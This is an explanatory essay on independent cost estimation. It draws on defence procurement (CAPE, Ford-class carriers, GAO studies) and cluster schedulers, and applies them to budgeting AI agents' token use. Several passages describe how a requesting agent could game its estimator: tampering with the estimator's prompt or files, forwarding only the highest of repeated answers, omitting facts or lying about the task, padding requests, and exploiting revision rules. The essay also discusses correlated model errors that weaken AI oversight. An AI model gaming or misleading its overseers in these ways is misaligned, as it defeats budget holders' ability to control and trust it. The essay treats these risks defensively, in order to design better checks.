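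### The right to see the costs

An outside estimator needs data that the programme would otherwise control. CAPE's director has a legal right to any defence department records the director considers necessary, including classified and proprietary ones, so the programme doesn't decide what is relevant. The services must also promptly send CAPE the results of their own estimates.

By law, estimates should be based, as far as practicable, on what past work actually cost. Contractors on major programmes therefore report their costs on contracts above $50 million, and CAPE oversees the system that collects the reports. Only CAPE's director can waive the general duty to collect cost data, so programme managers can't end the reporting themselves.

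Congress has raised the programme size at which that duty begins. Before December 2024 it applied to programmes above $100 million. The U.S. Code's *Guidelines and collection method for acquisition of cost data* now ties it to the thresholds for a "major system". The 2026 act raised those thresholds from $115 million to $275 million for research and from $540 million to $1.3 billion in total, according to *FY2026 NDAA*, a summary by the law firm McCarter & English. This saves smaller programmes some paperwork, but future estimators will have fewer records of them to use as a reference class.

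Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes two other changes that affect estimators and their data. The act puts some cost estimators under the direct control of the executives who run groups of programmes. It also exempts companies that do little traditional defence work from several rules on cost estimating and reporting. Neither change removes CAPE's own powers, but CAPE may have less information to draw on when it uses them.

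Even before these changes, CAPE had too few people and, despite its legal right to data, too little data to do all its required cost work rigorously. This finding comes from a 2018 study by the research organisation RAND, cited by the Congressional Research Service.

### The Ford-class carriers

The Navy's Ford-class aircraft carriers show what can happen when labour data are missing or late. *GAO: Ford-class Carriers Need Independent Cost Estimates*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, recounts GAO's finding that the cost of the first ship, the Gerald R. Ford, rose from $10.5 billion to $12.9 billion. The Navy had designed the ship while still developing its radar, aircraft launcher and arresting gear, which stops aircraft as they land.

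The Navy expected the second ship, the John F. Kennedy, to take far fewer labour hours than the first because of lessons learned from building it. GAO pointed out that no carrier programme had achieved so large a reduction. CAPE and the Naval Center for Cost Analysis, the Navy's own estimating office, needed records of labour hours to test the claim. They received little or no data, and what they received came too late to influence the budget.

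Officials at the Naval Center fell back on the savings that shipbuilders had achieved on earlier carriers, and thought labour costs for the two ships could rise by more than $100 million. This reference-class forecast was sensible, but only the current labour records could show whether this shipyard was improving faster than its predecessors.

Nobody made an independent estimate for either ship between 2004 and 2015. By then the programme had received $15 billion. Congress had capped the Kennedy's cost at $11.4 billion, and in 2015 the Secretary of Defense's office expected the ship to exceed the cap by $235 million. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office put the excess at about $400 million. The Navy also reported costs for the whole class, which GAO said obscured cost growth on each ship.

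An independent estimate might not have kept the first ship's cost down, since much of the increase came from unproven technology. But it could have warned Congress before most of the money was spent. CAPE had held its legal right to records since 2009, but that right was of little use when the data didn't arrive in time.

People who run agents can avoid much of this trouble, because the system that runs an agent can meter its tokens and send the figures to the estimator without waiting for the agent to report them. The system has to meter each task separately, though. If five agents share one account, the estimator sees only the total, which can hide one agent's overrun just as the figures for the Kennedy's class could hide the Kennedy's.

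### Who controls the estimator

CAPE's estimators for the Ford class were independent in authority, since the programme's managers couldn't tell CAPE what to do. They weren't independent in information, because they relied on others for the labour data. Two more kinds of independence matter for an AI estimator. Independence of method means the estimator reaches its figure in a different way from the requester, and independence of order means it does so before seeing the request.

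Independence is a matter of degree. CAPE is outside the programme and the service but inside the department that wants the weapon. It also helps draw up the department's budget, and its acting director told the Senate Armed Services Committee that planning and budgeting had taken up the most time. The Congressional Budget Office is further removed because it works for Congress. Its forecast for the Kennedy was higher than the department's, but it came two years later, so the difference may have nothing to do with independence.

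An AI estimator isn't independent if the requesting agent can write its prompt, change its settings or edit its files. This could easily happen when the agent starts the estimator as a helper and passes on its answer. Even without altering anything, the agent could inflate the estimate by asking several times and forwarding only the highest answer. If about two thirds of the estimator's answers fall within a factor of 1.4 of the median, the highest of five will typically be about 1.5 times the median. The budget holder should therefore start the estimator, receive its answers directly and keep a log of every query.

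Incentives can also compromise an estimator that nobody interferes with. A company that sells tokens earns more when its customers set generous budgets. An estimator trained to prevent tasks from running out of money will learn to guess high, because it isn't penalized for the surplus. It is better to score the estimator on how far its estimates are from the metered costs, provided the agent doesn't simply spend whatever it is given.

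### What the estimator can find out for itself

CAPE's information isn't fully independent, because the programme office writes the task description that both its own estimate and CAPE's start from. If the description leaves out a radar, both estimates may leave it out too, so they can agree closely and still be far too low.

An estimator for a software repair can often check the agent's description of the job by opening the library, counting the files and running the tests once to see how much they print. It can also read the metered costs of earlier repairs. An estimator that sees only the agent's summary has no independent source of information, even if it runs on another company's servers. The agent could influence the estimate by leaving things out or making false statements.

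The estimator must also be free to choose what to inspect, as CAPE's director is. If the agent chooses which files to show, it can pick the longest and most tangled ones without saying anything untrue. Read-only access to the whole library solves that problem, but reading the library also uses tokens. For small tasks, a full inspection could use more tokens than the repair, as some self-estimates did in the experiment by Bai and colleagues. A statistical forecast that takes little compute is more sensible for those tasks, and full inspection can be kept for large requests.

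### Models that make the same mistakes

The simplest AI estimator is a second copy of the model that made the request. The budget holder can control this copy and give it separate data, but it will tend to reason about the task in the same way as the first. If the first copy's estimate leaves out the rereading of a long file in later calls, the second's may well leave it out too.

The effect on a check is easy to calculate. Suppose the requester and the estimator both give honest estimates, and that their errors on a logarithmic scale have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ. Then

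standard deviation of the gap = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

standard deviation of the error in their average = σ√((1 + ρ)/2)

If each figure is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Typical gap between the two figures | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 1.77 | factor of 1.33 |
| 0.5 | factor of 1.50 | factor of 1.42 |
| 0.8 | factor of 1.29 | factor of 1.47 |

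As the correlation between the two estimates' errors rises, the estimates agree more closely, but their average becomes less accurate. A budget holder who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy will therefore be most confident when the second estimate has added the least information. A constant bias shared by both estimates is worse still, because it doesn't change the difference between them.

Language models share many errors, even models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Some of the agreement may come from questions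 with one especially tempting wrong answer, but an estimator would also face tempting mistakes.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common, but the errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. An estimator that resembles the agent might therefore be too easily persuaded if it reads the agent's reasons for a large request.

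Those studies didn't test cost estimates. Experiments in 2026 did, and their results suggest the same conclusion, although they didn't report correlations between models' errors. Bai et al. and Lin et al. found that agents tended to underestimate their costs whichever model they ran on, so switching to another company's model would probably not have removed the bias.

Using a different estimation method is safer than using a different model. The median of past repairs is calculated without any reasoning about the new one, so it can't contain the agent's misunderstanding of the code. TokenCast's forecasts before a task starts don't depend on the agent's reasoning either. Both methods have errors, especially on unfamiliar work, but those errors are unlikely to come from misreading the bug.

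Asking the same model several times with different prompts doesn't give the same protection, because averaging the answers removes some random variation but leaves the error they share.

### Estimating before seeing the request

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect called anchoring. In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known demonstration, published in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

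*Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation* (Aranda and Easterbrook, 2005) reports the same effect in software. Participants read a description of a project and estimated how long it would take. For some, the description included a guess of 2 months from somebody who admitted having no experience of estimating, and for others the guess was 20 months. The second group's estimates were more than twice as long on average.

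Agents may also anchor. Two of the models that Bai and colleagues tested gave lower estimates without a worked example in the prompt. They may have learned something from the example about how costs build up, so the drop doesn't prove that they were copying its number. It is still a good reason to keep the agent's 9 million out of the estimator's prompt.

The defence procedure doesn't guarantee this kind of independence. The law gives CAPE prompt access to the services' estimates and doesn't require it to finish its own first. An analyst who has seen the Navy's figure can't forget it, but a new run of an AI estimator has no memory of the request unless somebody supplies it. The budget holder can remove the amount from the task description, and needs to remove earlier budgets and phrases such as "a very large job" too. The budget holder can then have the estimator record its figure, and open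 the request only after that.

A tester can also measure how strongly an estimator anchors. Suppose it estimates 3 million tokens for a repair without seeing a request, and 4.5 million when the prompt mentions a request for 9 million. Its estimate has moved a quarter of the way towards the request. That could be reasonable if the agent making the request knows something useful. But if the tester made up the 9 million and told the estimator so, the number contains no information, and any movement towards it is anchoring. Repeating the test on many tasks would show whether the shift is larger than the usual variation between answers.

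### What only the requester knows

The requester often knows the task best, so an estimator that ignores everything the requester knows will lose accuracy. Developers who knew the code predicted working times better than Claude did, and agents did better than TokenCast in new areas of work. The Ford-class estimators had the same problem, since the shipyard's current labour hours would have been more informative than the average of past carriers.

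Most of that loss is avoidable, because the estimator needs the agent's information about the task but not the amount it requested. The estimator can record a first estimate, then ask the agent what is unusual about the task and revise the estimate only for what it can confirm. Keeping both estimates shows how much the agent's information changed the result.

In the invented library repair, the agent might explain its request for 9 million tokens by pointing out that the tests print 8,000 tokens each time they run. The estimator can confirm this by running the tests. A long repair of 80 calls might run them after every 16 calls. Later calls would then reread the first output 64 times, the second 48 times, the third 32 times, the fourth 16 times and the last not at all, for a total of 160 rereadings. At 8,000 tokens each, these add 1.28 million tokens and raise the top of the estimator's range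 from 5.1 million to about 6.4 million. The agent's explanation is true and relevant, but it accounts for only about a third of the 3.9 million tokens between its request and the top of the original range.

Some knowledge is harder to check. An agent that has worked in the library for months may expect trouble without being able to point to a file that proves it. The estimator can then look at what happened when the agent asked for more than the independent estimate in the past. If actual use exceeded the estimate by an average of 30% of the difference, a request for 9 million tokens against an estimate of 3 million would justify a revised estimate of 4.8 million. This works only if the agent's requests are honest and it doesn't use tokens just because they are available. An agent that learned the rule could gain 3 million tokens by asking for 10 million more.

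## How accurate defence independent estimates have been

An independent estimate is useful only if it shows which requests to distrust. The Defense Department relied on independent estimates for more than thirty years before anyone published a direct test of their accuracy. The test came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government. *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems* (McNicol, Tyson and colleagues, 2005) compared each weapon's later cost with the military service's estimate and the independent estimate.

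### Twenty-five weapons programmes

The researchers began with 63 programmes that had entered full engineering development between 1985 and 1998, but could find both estimates and the other data they needed for only 25. They looked only at procurement, the cost of buying a weapon once it has been developed. They adjusted for inflation, for changes in the number bought, and for improvements that the services chose to add later.

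An estimate counted as acceptable if the weapon's cost came within 25% of it in either direction. The lower limit is arbitrary, but the upper limit comes from a 1982 law that requires the department to justify a programme to Congress once its unit cost has grown by more than 25%.

In those years, the service's figure was the default budget. As a rule of thumb, cost became an issue at the decision meeting only if the independent estimate was more than 10% higher. McNicol and colleagues divided the programmes at that line:

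| Programmes | Estimate | Too low | Acceptable | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 where the estimates roughly agreed | Service | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| | Independent | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| 8 where the independent estimate was over 10% higher | Service | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| | Independent | 2 | 4 | 2 |

When the two estimates roughly agreed, the service's figure proved realistic in 14 of 17 programmes. When the independent estimate was over 10% higher, which served as a warning, the service's figure proved too low in six of eight programmes, and the other two warnings were false alarms. Across all the programmes, eight service estimates were too low, and the independent estimators had warned of six of them. If their warnings had been unrelated to the outcome, they would have done that well less than 1% of the time.

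However, many of the scores depend on judgment. Only ten of the 17 programmes in the first group stayed within 25%. Six overran by more, but the researchers counted four of these as acceptable because an earlier study had found other major causes. That may be fair to the estimators, who can't be expected to foresee a badly run contract, but the budget holder still runs short of money.

If those four count as failures, 59% of the programmes on which the estimates agreed went on to have an acceptable cost. In a larger database of 138 weapons programmes, 66% stayed within the same limits, so on the unadjusted figures officials had no extra reason for reassurance when the estimates agreed. The estimators would also have warned of only six of the 12 service estimates that were too low, and the chance of doing that well by luck rises to about 8%.

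The researchers also had to use judgment for four of the eight programmes in the second group, because they couldn't calculate cost growth from the data. They scored the independent estimate for these four as acceptable if it had correctly identified a major flaw in the service's figure. In two other programmes, the independent estimators were right to warn, but their own figure was still more than 25% too low.

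The sample is also very small, so six correct warnings out of eight are consistent, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 97%. The 25 programmes may not be typical of the original 63, since they are the ones whose records survived. For 14 of the 25, the approved baseline was well below both estimates, so some of the growth measured from it may not be the estimators' fault. McNicol and colleagues call their results indicative rather than definitive.

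### One programme funded at the higher figure

McNicol and colleagues also looked for two signs that funding a programme at the independent estimate had become a self-fulfilling prophecy. One was the service adding features without needing more money, and the other was the department taking money away without having to cut anything.

Officials had funded only one of the 25 programmes entirely at the independent figure, so only that one could be checked for excess funding. The figure was nearly double the service's estimate, yet the programme still overran it by 20% to 25% and showed neither sign of excess funding. The higher budget was not too generous in this case, but one programme can't show whether budgets set at the independent figure generally are. A proper test would need a group of programmes with large gaps between the two estimates, some funded at the lower figure and others at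 the higher one.

### Cost growth before and after independent estimates

Researchers had previously judged independent estimates by whether cost growth fell after the Pentagon introduced them. McNicol and colleagues give these averages for procurement:

| Years of approval | Programmes | Average cost growth | Programmes with growth over 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–73 | 15 | 30% | 40% |
| 1974–83 | 40 | 16% | 20% |
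| 1984–92 | 57 | 16% | 19% |
| 1993–97 | 26 | 18% | 38% |

The first full year in which the Pentagon's cost group, CAPE's predecessor, could influence estimates was 1974, and average cost growth then fell by almost half. But the Pentagon also began reviewing the services' estimates at about that time. Knowing that somebody would question their figures may have made the services more careful, whether or not the independent estimates were accurate. Cost growth didn't fall again after Congress made independent estimates compulsory in 1983, or after the Pentagon enlarged the cost group in 1992.

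Another explanation is the defence budget. McNicol (2018), in *Further Evidence on Program Duration and Unit Cost Growth*, found that unit costs grew more in programmes approved when money for new weapons was short. In one budget cycle, unit costs in these programmes grew by an average of 18% if the programme finished before the next funding boom and 42% if it continued into the boom. In the following cycle, the averages were 12% and 44%. Some of the programmes that continued into a boom had probably started with unrealistically low estimates and used the extra money to cover the shortfall. Others may have used it to add features they couldn't afford before.

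After allowing for the budget climate at approval, McNicol found that cost growth fell after reforms in 1969 and stayed lower until at least 2009. Later changes to the process did not reduce it further. The 1969 reforms seem to have worked mainly by preventing extreme cost growth. Among programmes approved when budgets were tight, three of the 16 from before the reforms had cost growth of at least 134%, compared with two of the 94 from after them.

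McNicol thinks cost growth fell mainly because initial estimates became more realistic, which is what independent estimates are meant to achieve. But the analysis treats 1970 to 1982 as one period, so it can't separate the effect of the cost group from that of the 1969 reforms. The programmes approved between 1970 and 1973 came after the reforms but mostly before the cost group could affect them, and their costs still grew by 30%. That counts slightly in favour of independent estimates, although there were only 15 such programmes.

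### CAPE's figures since 2009

The department's own account of CAPE is much more favourable. The House Armed Services Committee had asked what return the department was getting from CAPE. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023) gives these figures in reply:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap between CAPE's estimate and the service's | 6.9% | 2.1% |
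| Median growth in acquisition cost | 27% | 3% |
| Breaches of the legal limits on unit-cost growth, per year | 6.25 | 2.27 |

The growth figures compare programmes approved for development in the ten years before the 2009 act that created CAPE with those approved in the ten years after it. The department attributes the improvement to post-2009 policies and more accurate estimates, helped by better methods and shared data on actual costs.

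The main problem is that the later programmes were younger. At the end of 2022, the earlier group had been in development or production for up to 23 years and the later group for three to 13 years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time from a programme's start to its first usable equipment at over 12 years, so many of the later programmes still had plenty of time to overrun. McNicol avoided this problem by using only completed programmes.

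A rough calculation suggests that age could explain more than half of the fall from 27% to 3%, but not all of it. It assumes that costs grow at a steady rate and that the earlier group took an average of 18.5 years to reach 27%. Growth would then have been about 12% after 8.5 years, roughly the average age of the later group. Age could explain more of the fall if most growth comes late, when production problems appear. Comparing the two groups at the same age would be a fairer test.

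The budget climate may also have helped. Some of the earlier programmes won approval in the lean years just before the defence boom that followed the attacks of September 2001, and McNicol found especially high cost growth under those conditions.

A median also does not show the most expensive failures. A Defense Department review, *Performance of Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015), found that the median two-year change in the funding that programmes needed had been near zero since 2009, but that outliers remained a problem.

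The smaller gap between the two estimates is harder to interpret. Better data could have made both more accurate. The services could also have corrected their figures before the formal comparison, which would be a sign that the check had already worked. McNicol and colleagues note that the cost group did some of its most useful work this way after 1992. It's also possible that the two sets of estimators now rely on the same data and make the same mistakes.

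The gap alone can't show which explanation is right. Under the earlier formula for two honest estimates, the gap would fall from 6.9% to 2.1% if both estimates became about three times as accurate, but also if the correlation between their errors rose from 0.5 to about 0.95 with no improvement in accuracy. Only the final costs can distinguish these cases, and many of the later programmes aren't finished.

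### Weapons costs in 2026

GAO's 2026 assessment gives little sign that the department has cost growth under control. Of the 72 major programmes with cost data, 46 reported increases over the past year, totalling $122 billion. Another 16 reported decreases totalling $47 billion, and ten reported no change. These figures don't directly measure the accuracy of independent estimates, because a programme's cost also rises when the department orders more weapons. Additional Ford-class aircraft carriers were one of the largest sources of growth among the 32 programmes GAO examined more closely.

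Some of the decreases are misleading too. The recorded cost of the Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle fell by 62% because the Army cancelled the programme after more than seven years of development. GAO therefore left the Booker out of its list of the largest decreases. An estimator should similarly mark an agent's unfinished runs.

The data have also become less complete. The department issued no comprehensive cost reports for fiscal year 2024, so GAO sometimes had to rely on reports from December 2023 where newer data were missing. Anyone repeating the 2005 study for CAPE's programmes may face the same shortage of records.

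### Estimates that officials overrode

Even an accurate estimate does nothing for the budget if officials fund a lower figure. GAO's *Space Acquisitions* (2006) describes three satellite programmes where this happened. The table gives costs in billions of 2006 dollars:

| Programme | Programme office | Independent estimate | Figure used | Estimate in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEHF, military communications | 6.0 | 8.7 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
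| NPOESS, weather | 7.2 for six satellites | 8.8 for six | 7.2 | 11.4 for four |
| SBIRS High, missile warning | 5.7 for five satellites | 5.6 for five | 3.6 | 10.2 for three |

The AEHF programme office expected ten times the capacity of the previous satellites at half the weight and half the cost. The independent estimators based their forecast on weight, which they considered the best single predictor of cost for such satellites. They noted that past programmes had achieved either lower weight or more capacity, but never both. By 2004 the weight of the communications equipment had more than doubled, from 1,694 to 3,659 pounds. Officials still used the programme office's figure. It isn't possible to tell from GAO's report whose estimate was right, because the 2006 estimate was the programme office's own and most of the testing was still to come.

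The disagreement over NPOESS was partly about how to use a reference class. The programme office looked at Aqua, a NASA satellite whose six sensors had taken 31 months to install and test. It subtracted 17 months for "unforeseen problems" and planned to install five sensors in the remaining 14 months. Removing setbacks from a reference class brings back the optimism it is supposed to correct. The independent estimators included the delays, added data from two other satellite programmes, and forecast 25 months.

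The independent estimate for NPOESS was closer than the programme office's, but it was also too low. By 2006 the programme was expected to cost 30% more than the independent figure and to deliver two fewer satellites.

Close agreement between two estimates can be poor evidence that either is accurate. For SBIRS High, the programme office and the independent estimators were only $0.1 billion apart in 1996, and both were far too low. The programme then received a budget of just $3.6 billion, because officials expected large savings from giving the contractor more responsibility and less oversight. The contractor planned to use far fewer systems engineers than similar programmes had needed. Design flaws went unnoticed until parts began to fail in testing.

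The final cost of an underfunded programme is an imperfect test of the original estimate, because a shortage of money can itself raise costs. A funding cut in 1998–99 made SBIRS High stop and restart work, and later led the department to split one order for five satellites into two. Independent estimators calculated that splitting the order would double the cost. Similarly, an agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a repair can waste money if a new run has to reread all the files.

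GAO chose these cases to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how often officials were wrong to override an estimate. But a senior member of the cost group told GAO that the services rarely used its estimates to set budgets. Programme offices knew this, so they had little reason to make their own estimates more realistic. GAO recommended that officials document and justify their choice of estimate, but the department objected that this would reduce officials' flexibility.

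### From weapons programmes to agents' requests

The defence record is mainly about requests that were too low, and it contains almost no evidence on whether an independent estimate can catch padding. In the 2005 study, only two service estimates proved too high, and the independent estimators caught neither. They roughly agreed with the service on one and gave an even higher figure for the other. The procedure wasn't designed to catch high requests either, since cost became an issue only when the independent estimate was higher than the service's. The independent estimate was lower in four programmes, by no more than two percentage points, and nobody raised the difference.

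Padding is also harder to find in cost records than underestimation, which shows up as an overrun. A programme with too large a budget may spend the surplus on extra features, so that its final cost matches the request. In the database of 138 programmes, 42 cost less than their baselines. McNicol and colleagues note that a deliberate overestimate can serve as a hidden reserve, but an underrun can also come from good management or luck. Padded programmes that spent their whole budget wouldn't be among the 42. An agent that pads its request and then uses every token it is given would be just as hard to spot.

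The 25% limit doesn't transfer well to agents either. With the lognormal spread assumed earlier for repeated runs of one repair, even an estimate equal to the true median would be within 25% of the actual cost on only about 55% of runs. A budget holder who applied the defence standard would wrongly rate a nearly perfect estimator as poor.

The lesson about overriding estimates also applies to AI agents, since a second estimate wastes compute if the budget holder always approves the agent's figure. The record of each task should also include the amount approved and the reason for choosing it. In defence, none of the official decision memos that McNicol and colleagues found showed which estimate the procurement budget came from.

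With agents, a budget holder can also run the comparison that McNicol and colleagues lacked. They could take 200 repairs where the agent asked for much more than the estimate, then fund a random half at the requested amount and the other half at the estimate. If the agent fixes more bugs with the larger budgets, it needed at least some of the extra money. If it uses more tokens but fixes no more bugs, the larger budgets were wasteful, though that alone wouldn't prove that the agent padded its requests.

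## Computing clusters that predict what a job needs

The defence record contains few requests that were too high, but operators of shared computing clusters have logged hundreds of thousands. A cluster is a group of linked computers that many people use. Users who submit a job (a program to run) must request a number of processors and a maximum running time, and often an amount of memory. The system measures what the job uses, so researchers can compare each request with actual use.

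Most of these schedulers start jobs in order of arrival and fill the gaps with short ones, a method called backfilling. Suppose a cluster has 100 processors and a running job will use 60 of them for three more hours. The next job in the queue needs all 100, so the other 40 would stand idle. EASY, the scheduler that introduced backfilling, reserves all 100 processors for the large job, starting in three hours. Until then, smaller jobs can use the 40 free processors if their users requested no more than three hours.

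Someone whose job takes two hours has a reason not to ask for four, because a longer request may mean a longer wait. But the scheduler kills any job that reaches its requested time, since otherwise a large job scheduled to follow it might start late. Asking for too little time can therefore destroy hours of work.

### Why people ask for too much

Mu'alem and Feitelson (2001), in *Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2*, compared requested and actual times for about 175,000 jobs on three supercomputers. Between 4% and 13% of jobs used exactly the time requested, but the scheduler had killed nearly all of those. Among jobs that ran for at least 90 seconds and ended normally, a job was about as likely to use 10% of its requested time as 90%. If the spread were perfectly even, half of these jobs would use less than half the time requested.

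An estimator can't correct such requests by scaling them all by the same factor, because it can infer little from a ten-hour request except that the job will probably take less than ten hours.

Users also favour round numbers. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson found in *Modeling User Runtime Estimates* that about 20 values, such as ten minutes or one hour, covered some 90% of jobs. On a machine at Cornell University, users requested the maximum of 18 hours for 24% of jobs. If they did so for every job, backfilling would almost stop, because no job would look short enough to fit a gap.

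Users might request too much time because they pad their estimates or because they don't know how long their jobs will take. Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?* They asked supercomputer users for an estimate, assured them that their jobs would not be killed if it was too low, and offered a reward for accuracy. About half of the users gave a more accurate figure, but average accuracy hardly changed. In a survey of this kind reported in a University of California San Diego dissertation, *On the user-scheduler relationship in high-performance computing*, average inaccuracy fell only from 61% to 57%.

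The dissertation concludes that padding doesn't explain the errors. That may be slightly overstated, since people who have already given one figure tend to stay near it. But if padding were the main cause, removing the reason for it should have reduced the errors much more. Asking agents for a more candid figure may likewise achieve little if they don't know how much compute, time or money a task will need.

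### Planning with one figure and stopping at another

The same people often run the same programs, so a scheduler could predict a job's running time from past jobs instead of relying on the user's request. Mu'alem and Feitelson tested this on the Cornell log by grouping jobs by user, program and number of processors. For each job, they predicted the average running time of earlier jobs in its group plus one and a half standard deviations. The predictions were more accurate than the users' requests, but 19.2% were too short, and the scheduler would have killed those jobs. With three standard deviations, it would have killed fewer jobs, but the predictions would have been much less accurate. They concluded that the approach wasn't feasible.

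Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson (2007), in *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates*, solved the problem by using two figures. The scheduler plans with a prediction, but kills a job only when it reaches the time its owner requested. Their method has four steps:

1. Predict that a job will take the average time of the same user's last two finished jobs. If there are none, or if the average exceeds the request, use the request.
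2. Use the predictions to make reservations and to decide which jobs fit the gaps.
3. If several waiting jobs fit a gap, start the one with the shortest prediction.
4. If a job outlasts its prediction, replace the prediction with the user's request.

Suppose a user in the earlier example, whose last two jobs took 1.5 and 2.1 hours, requests four hours on the 40 idle processors. The scheduler predicts 1.8 hours, so the job fits the three-hour gap and starts at once. When the job is still running after 1.8 hours, the scheduler raises its estimate to the full four hours and delays the large job's reservation by an hour. The small job finishes after two hours, and the reservation returns to its original time.

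When Tsafrir and colleagues left out the fourth step, the predictions were still more accurate than the requests, but performance became up to ten times worse. A job that had outlasted its prediction looked as if it should already have finished, so the scheduler reserved its processors for the next large job immediately, leaving no gap for short jobs to fill.

They tested the full method by replaying logs of about 409,000 jobs from four machines. The table gives the average wait in minutes. The last two columns include the shortest-job-first rule.

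| Machine | User requests | Predictions | Predictions, shortest first | Actual times, shortest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego SP2 | 363 | 326 | 327 | 278 |
| Cornell | 21 | 16 | 14 | 19 |
| Stockholm | 114 | 96 | 95 | 91 |
| San Diego Blue Horizon | 130 | 102 | 87 | 87 |

Predictions alone shortened waits by an average of 18%, and the full method by 23%. Tsafrir and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the smaller of the estimated and actual times by the larger. By this measure, the requests were 31% to 47% accurate and the predictions 60% to 62%. The predictions were still rough, but on three of the machines, knowing the actual times would have helped little or not at all. It would have helped more on the San Diego SP2, the busiest machine.

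The method also broke more reservations. Under the full method, 1.3% to 3.8% of jobs started later than the scheduler had planned, compared with 0.1% to 1.5% with user requests. But the average delay was shorter, falling from 513 minutes to 86 on the San Diego SP2.

Doubling the users' requests also cut the average wait by 10%, which had led some researchers to think that inaccurate requests were useful. Tsafrir and colleagues found that doubling moved the large job's reservation later, so short jobs kept starting ahead of it. Short jobs waited less, but the large job waited longer. Doubling the jobs' actual running times worked even better than doubling the requests. Tests of an estimator should therefore measure its errors directly as well as the results of using it.

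Tsafrir and colleagues tried 8,640 versions of the predictor and its settings on each log. Using more past jobs generally made scheduling worse, and using a user's latest one or two jobs worked better than searching for the most similar ones. This is consistent with the advice to match a reference class closely, because cluster users tend to submit bursts of nearly identical jobs, so the latest job is usually a close match already. The same predictor would be much less accurate for an agent that alternates between fixing typing errors and redesigning databases.

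A replay also can't show how users would react to the new rules. Adaptive Computing's *User Feedback Loops*, part of the manual for a widely used scheduler, explains that people change what they submit when they learn how the system treats their jobs. Under Tsafrir and colleagues' method, a user with a record of short jobs gains little from a tight request. Some users would probably start requesting the maximum every time, which would make the kill limit useless as a safeguard.

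### Limits from a moving record of use

Google went further and let software set the limit. Its internal clusters run many services that stay up for months, each as identical copies spread over several machines. Teams used to set the copies' processor and memory limits by hand, and they set them high because a copy that runs out of memory stops running. Google charged teams for what they reserved, whether or not they used it, but this had only a limited effect on how much they reserved.

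Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, describe the system that took over. It records each service's use in five-minute blocks and gives recent blocks more weight:

weight = 2^(−age / half-life)

Autopilot halves the weight of a processor reading every 12 hours and of a memory reading every 48 hours, so a week-old memory reading counts about an eleventh as much as a new one. For batch jobs, which can tolerate temporary slowdowns, it bases the processor limit on average use. For memory, it uses the 98th percentile, or the recent peak if the job tolerates failures poorly. It then adds a safety margin of 10% to 15% and applies the highest recommendation from the past hour, so limits rise quickly and fall slowly.

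Autopilot weights its percentiles by the amount used. Rzadca and colleagues give the example of a load that is 1 unit for nine periods and 10 units for the tenth. A limit of 1 unit is enough 90% of the time, but 9 of the 19 units of work are above it. Agent budgets set at an unweighted percentile have the same weakness. In the invented record of 20 repairs, 4.2 million tokens was enough for 80% of the repairs, but the other four used 45% of all the tokens.

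A second version of Autopilot runs many such rules side by side, with different safety margins and rates of forgetting. It scores each rule on the job's past use:

cost = a × (readings above the limit) + b × (readings below the limit) + c × (changes of limit)

The weights a, b and c reflect what failures, idle machines and disruption cost Google. The rule with the lowest cost, including a small penalty for switching rules, sets the limit. Google can score limits it never tried because a service uses mostly the same amount of memory whatever its limit.

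Rzadca and colleagues compared 5,000 jobs of each type over a month. A hard memory limit kills a copy of a job as soon as it exceeds the limit, while a soft limit, which Autopilot uses, lets the copy continue if the machine has spare memory.

| Limit | Average share of memory unused | Job-days with no memory failures | Job-days with serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, hard | 60% | 98.7% | 807 |
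| Manual, soft | 46% | 97.5% | 994 |
| Autopilot, moving record | 31% | over 99.5% | 131 |
| Autopilot, best of many rules | 23% | over 99.5% | 98 |

A job-day is one job running for one day, and "serious" means that about five copies of the job, or a seventh of them if that was more, ran out of memory. Autopilot did better than people on both measures of failure while reserving less. The version that chose among rules had more individual failures than the simpler one (0.013 per copy per day against 0.002), but it concentrated them where the surviving copies could take over the work.

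This wasn't a controlled trial, and teams may have kept manual limits for their most erratic jobs. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. Average unused memory fell from 75% to 20%, and the number of job-days with a memory failure fell from 348 to 48. Nearly all of these jobs also moved from hard to soft limits when they switched, which probably explains some of the drop in failures. The sample also leaves out jobs that tried to switch and couldn't.

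Autopilot did worse on new jobs. It learns about each job separately, so a new one starts without a record, and jobs less than a day old had much more unused memory than older ones. Even after two weeks, new jobs still had slightly more unused memory than long-running services.

A later paper from Google, *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021), predicts the peak use of a whole machine instead of relying on the limits of the separate tasks on it, because those tasks rarely all peak together. The method let Google use 10% to 16% more of the machines' processor capacity. Someone who funds many agents could similarly keep one shared reserve instead of a large margin for each task.

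### Agents are harder to predict than cluster jobs

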